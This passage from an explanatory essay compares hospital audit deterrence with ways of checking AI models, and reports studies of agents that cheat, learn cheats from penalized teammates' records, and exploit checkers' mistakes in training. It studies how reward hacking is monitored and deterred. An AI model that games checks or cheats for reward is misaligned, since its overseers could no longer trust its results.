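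News that another company had been fined also increased compliance in some cases. With the small fine and a more weakly worded rule, this news raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent. Vaid's agents responded much less to news of a penalized teammate, perhaps because they could also learn how to cheat from the same record. None of these models stood to lose anything, and Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of training predicted which models would respond to a threat. A developer relying on deterrence would have to test it separately for each model.

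Unpredictable checks carry over better to model training because they don't depend on fear. A hospital can't prepare for an audit it can't foresee, and training can't exploit a checker's mistakes if they follow no pattern. Separate audits that never feed into training also carry over, as Kutasov's results show. The case for independence is strong, but Vaid's reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected almost every cheat. It had no stake in the result, which may matter more than being a different model when the cheat is easy to recognize. For subtler faults, the judges in the rubric experiments made similar kinds of mistakes, so a second model may add less protection than it seems.

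Hospitals stayed cautious after Medicare paused most of its recovery audits. This lasting caution is the lesson least likely to carry over to model training, which has no comparable restraint. If the developer stops penalizing a cheat while the loophole still increases the reward, training will reinforce the cheat the next time the model tries it.
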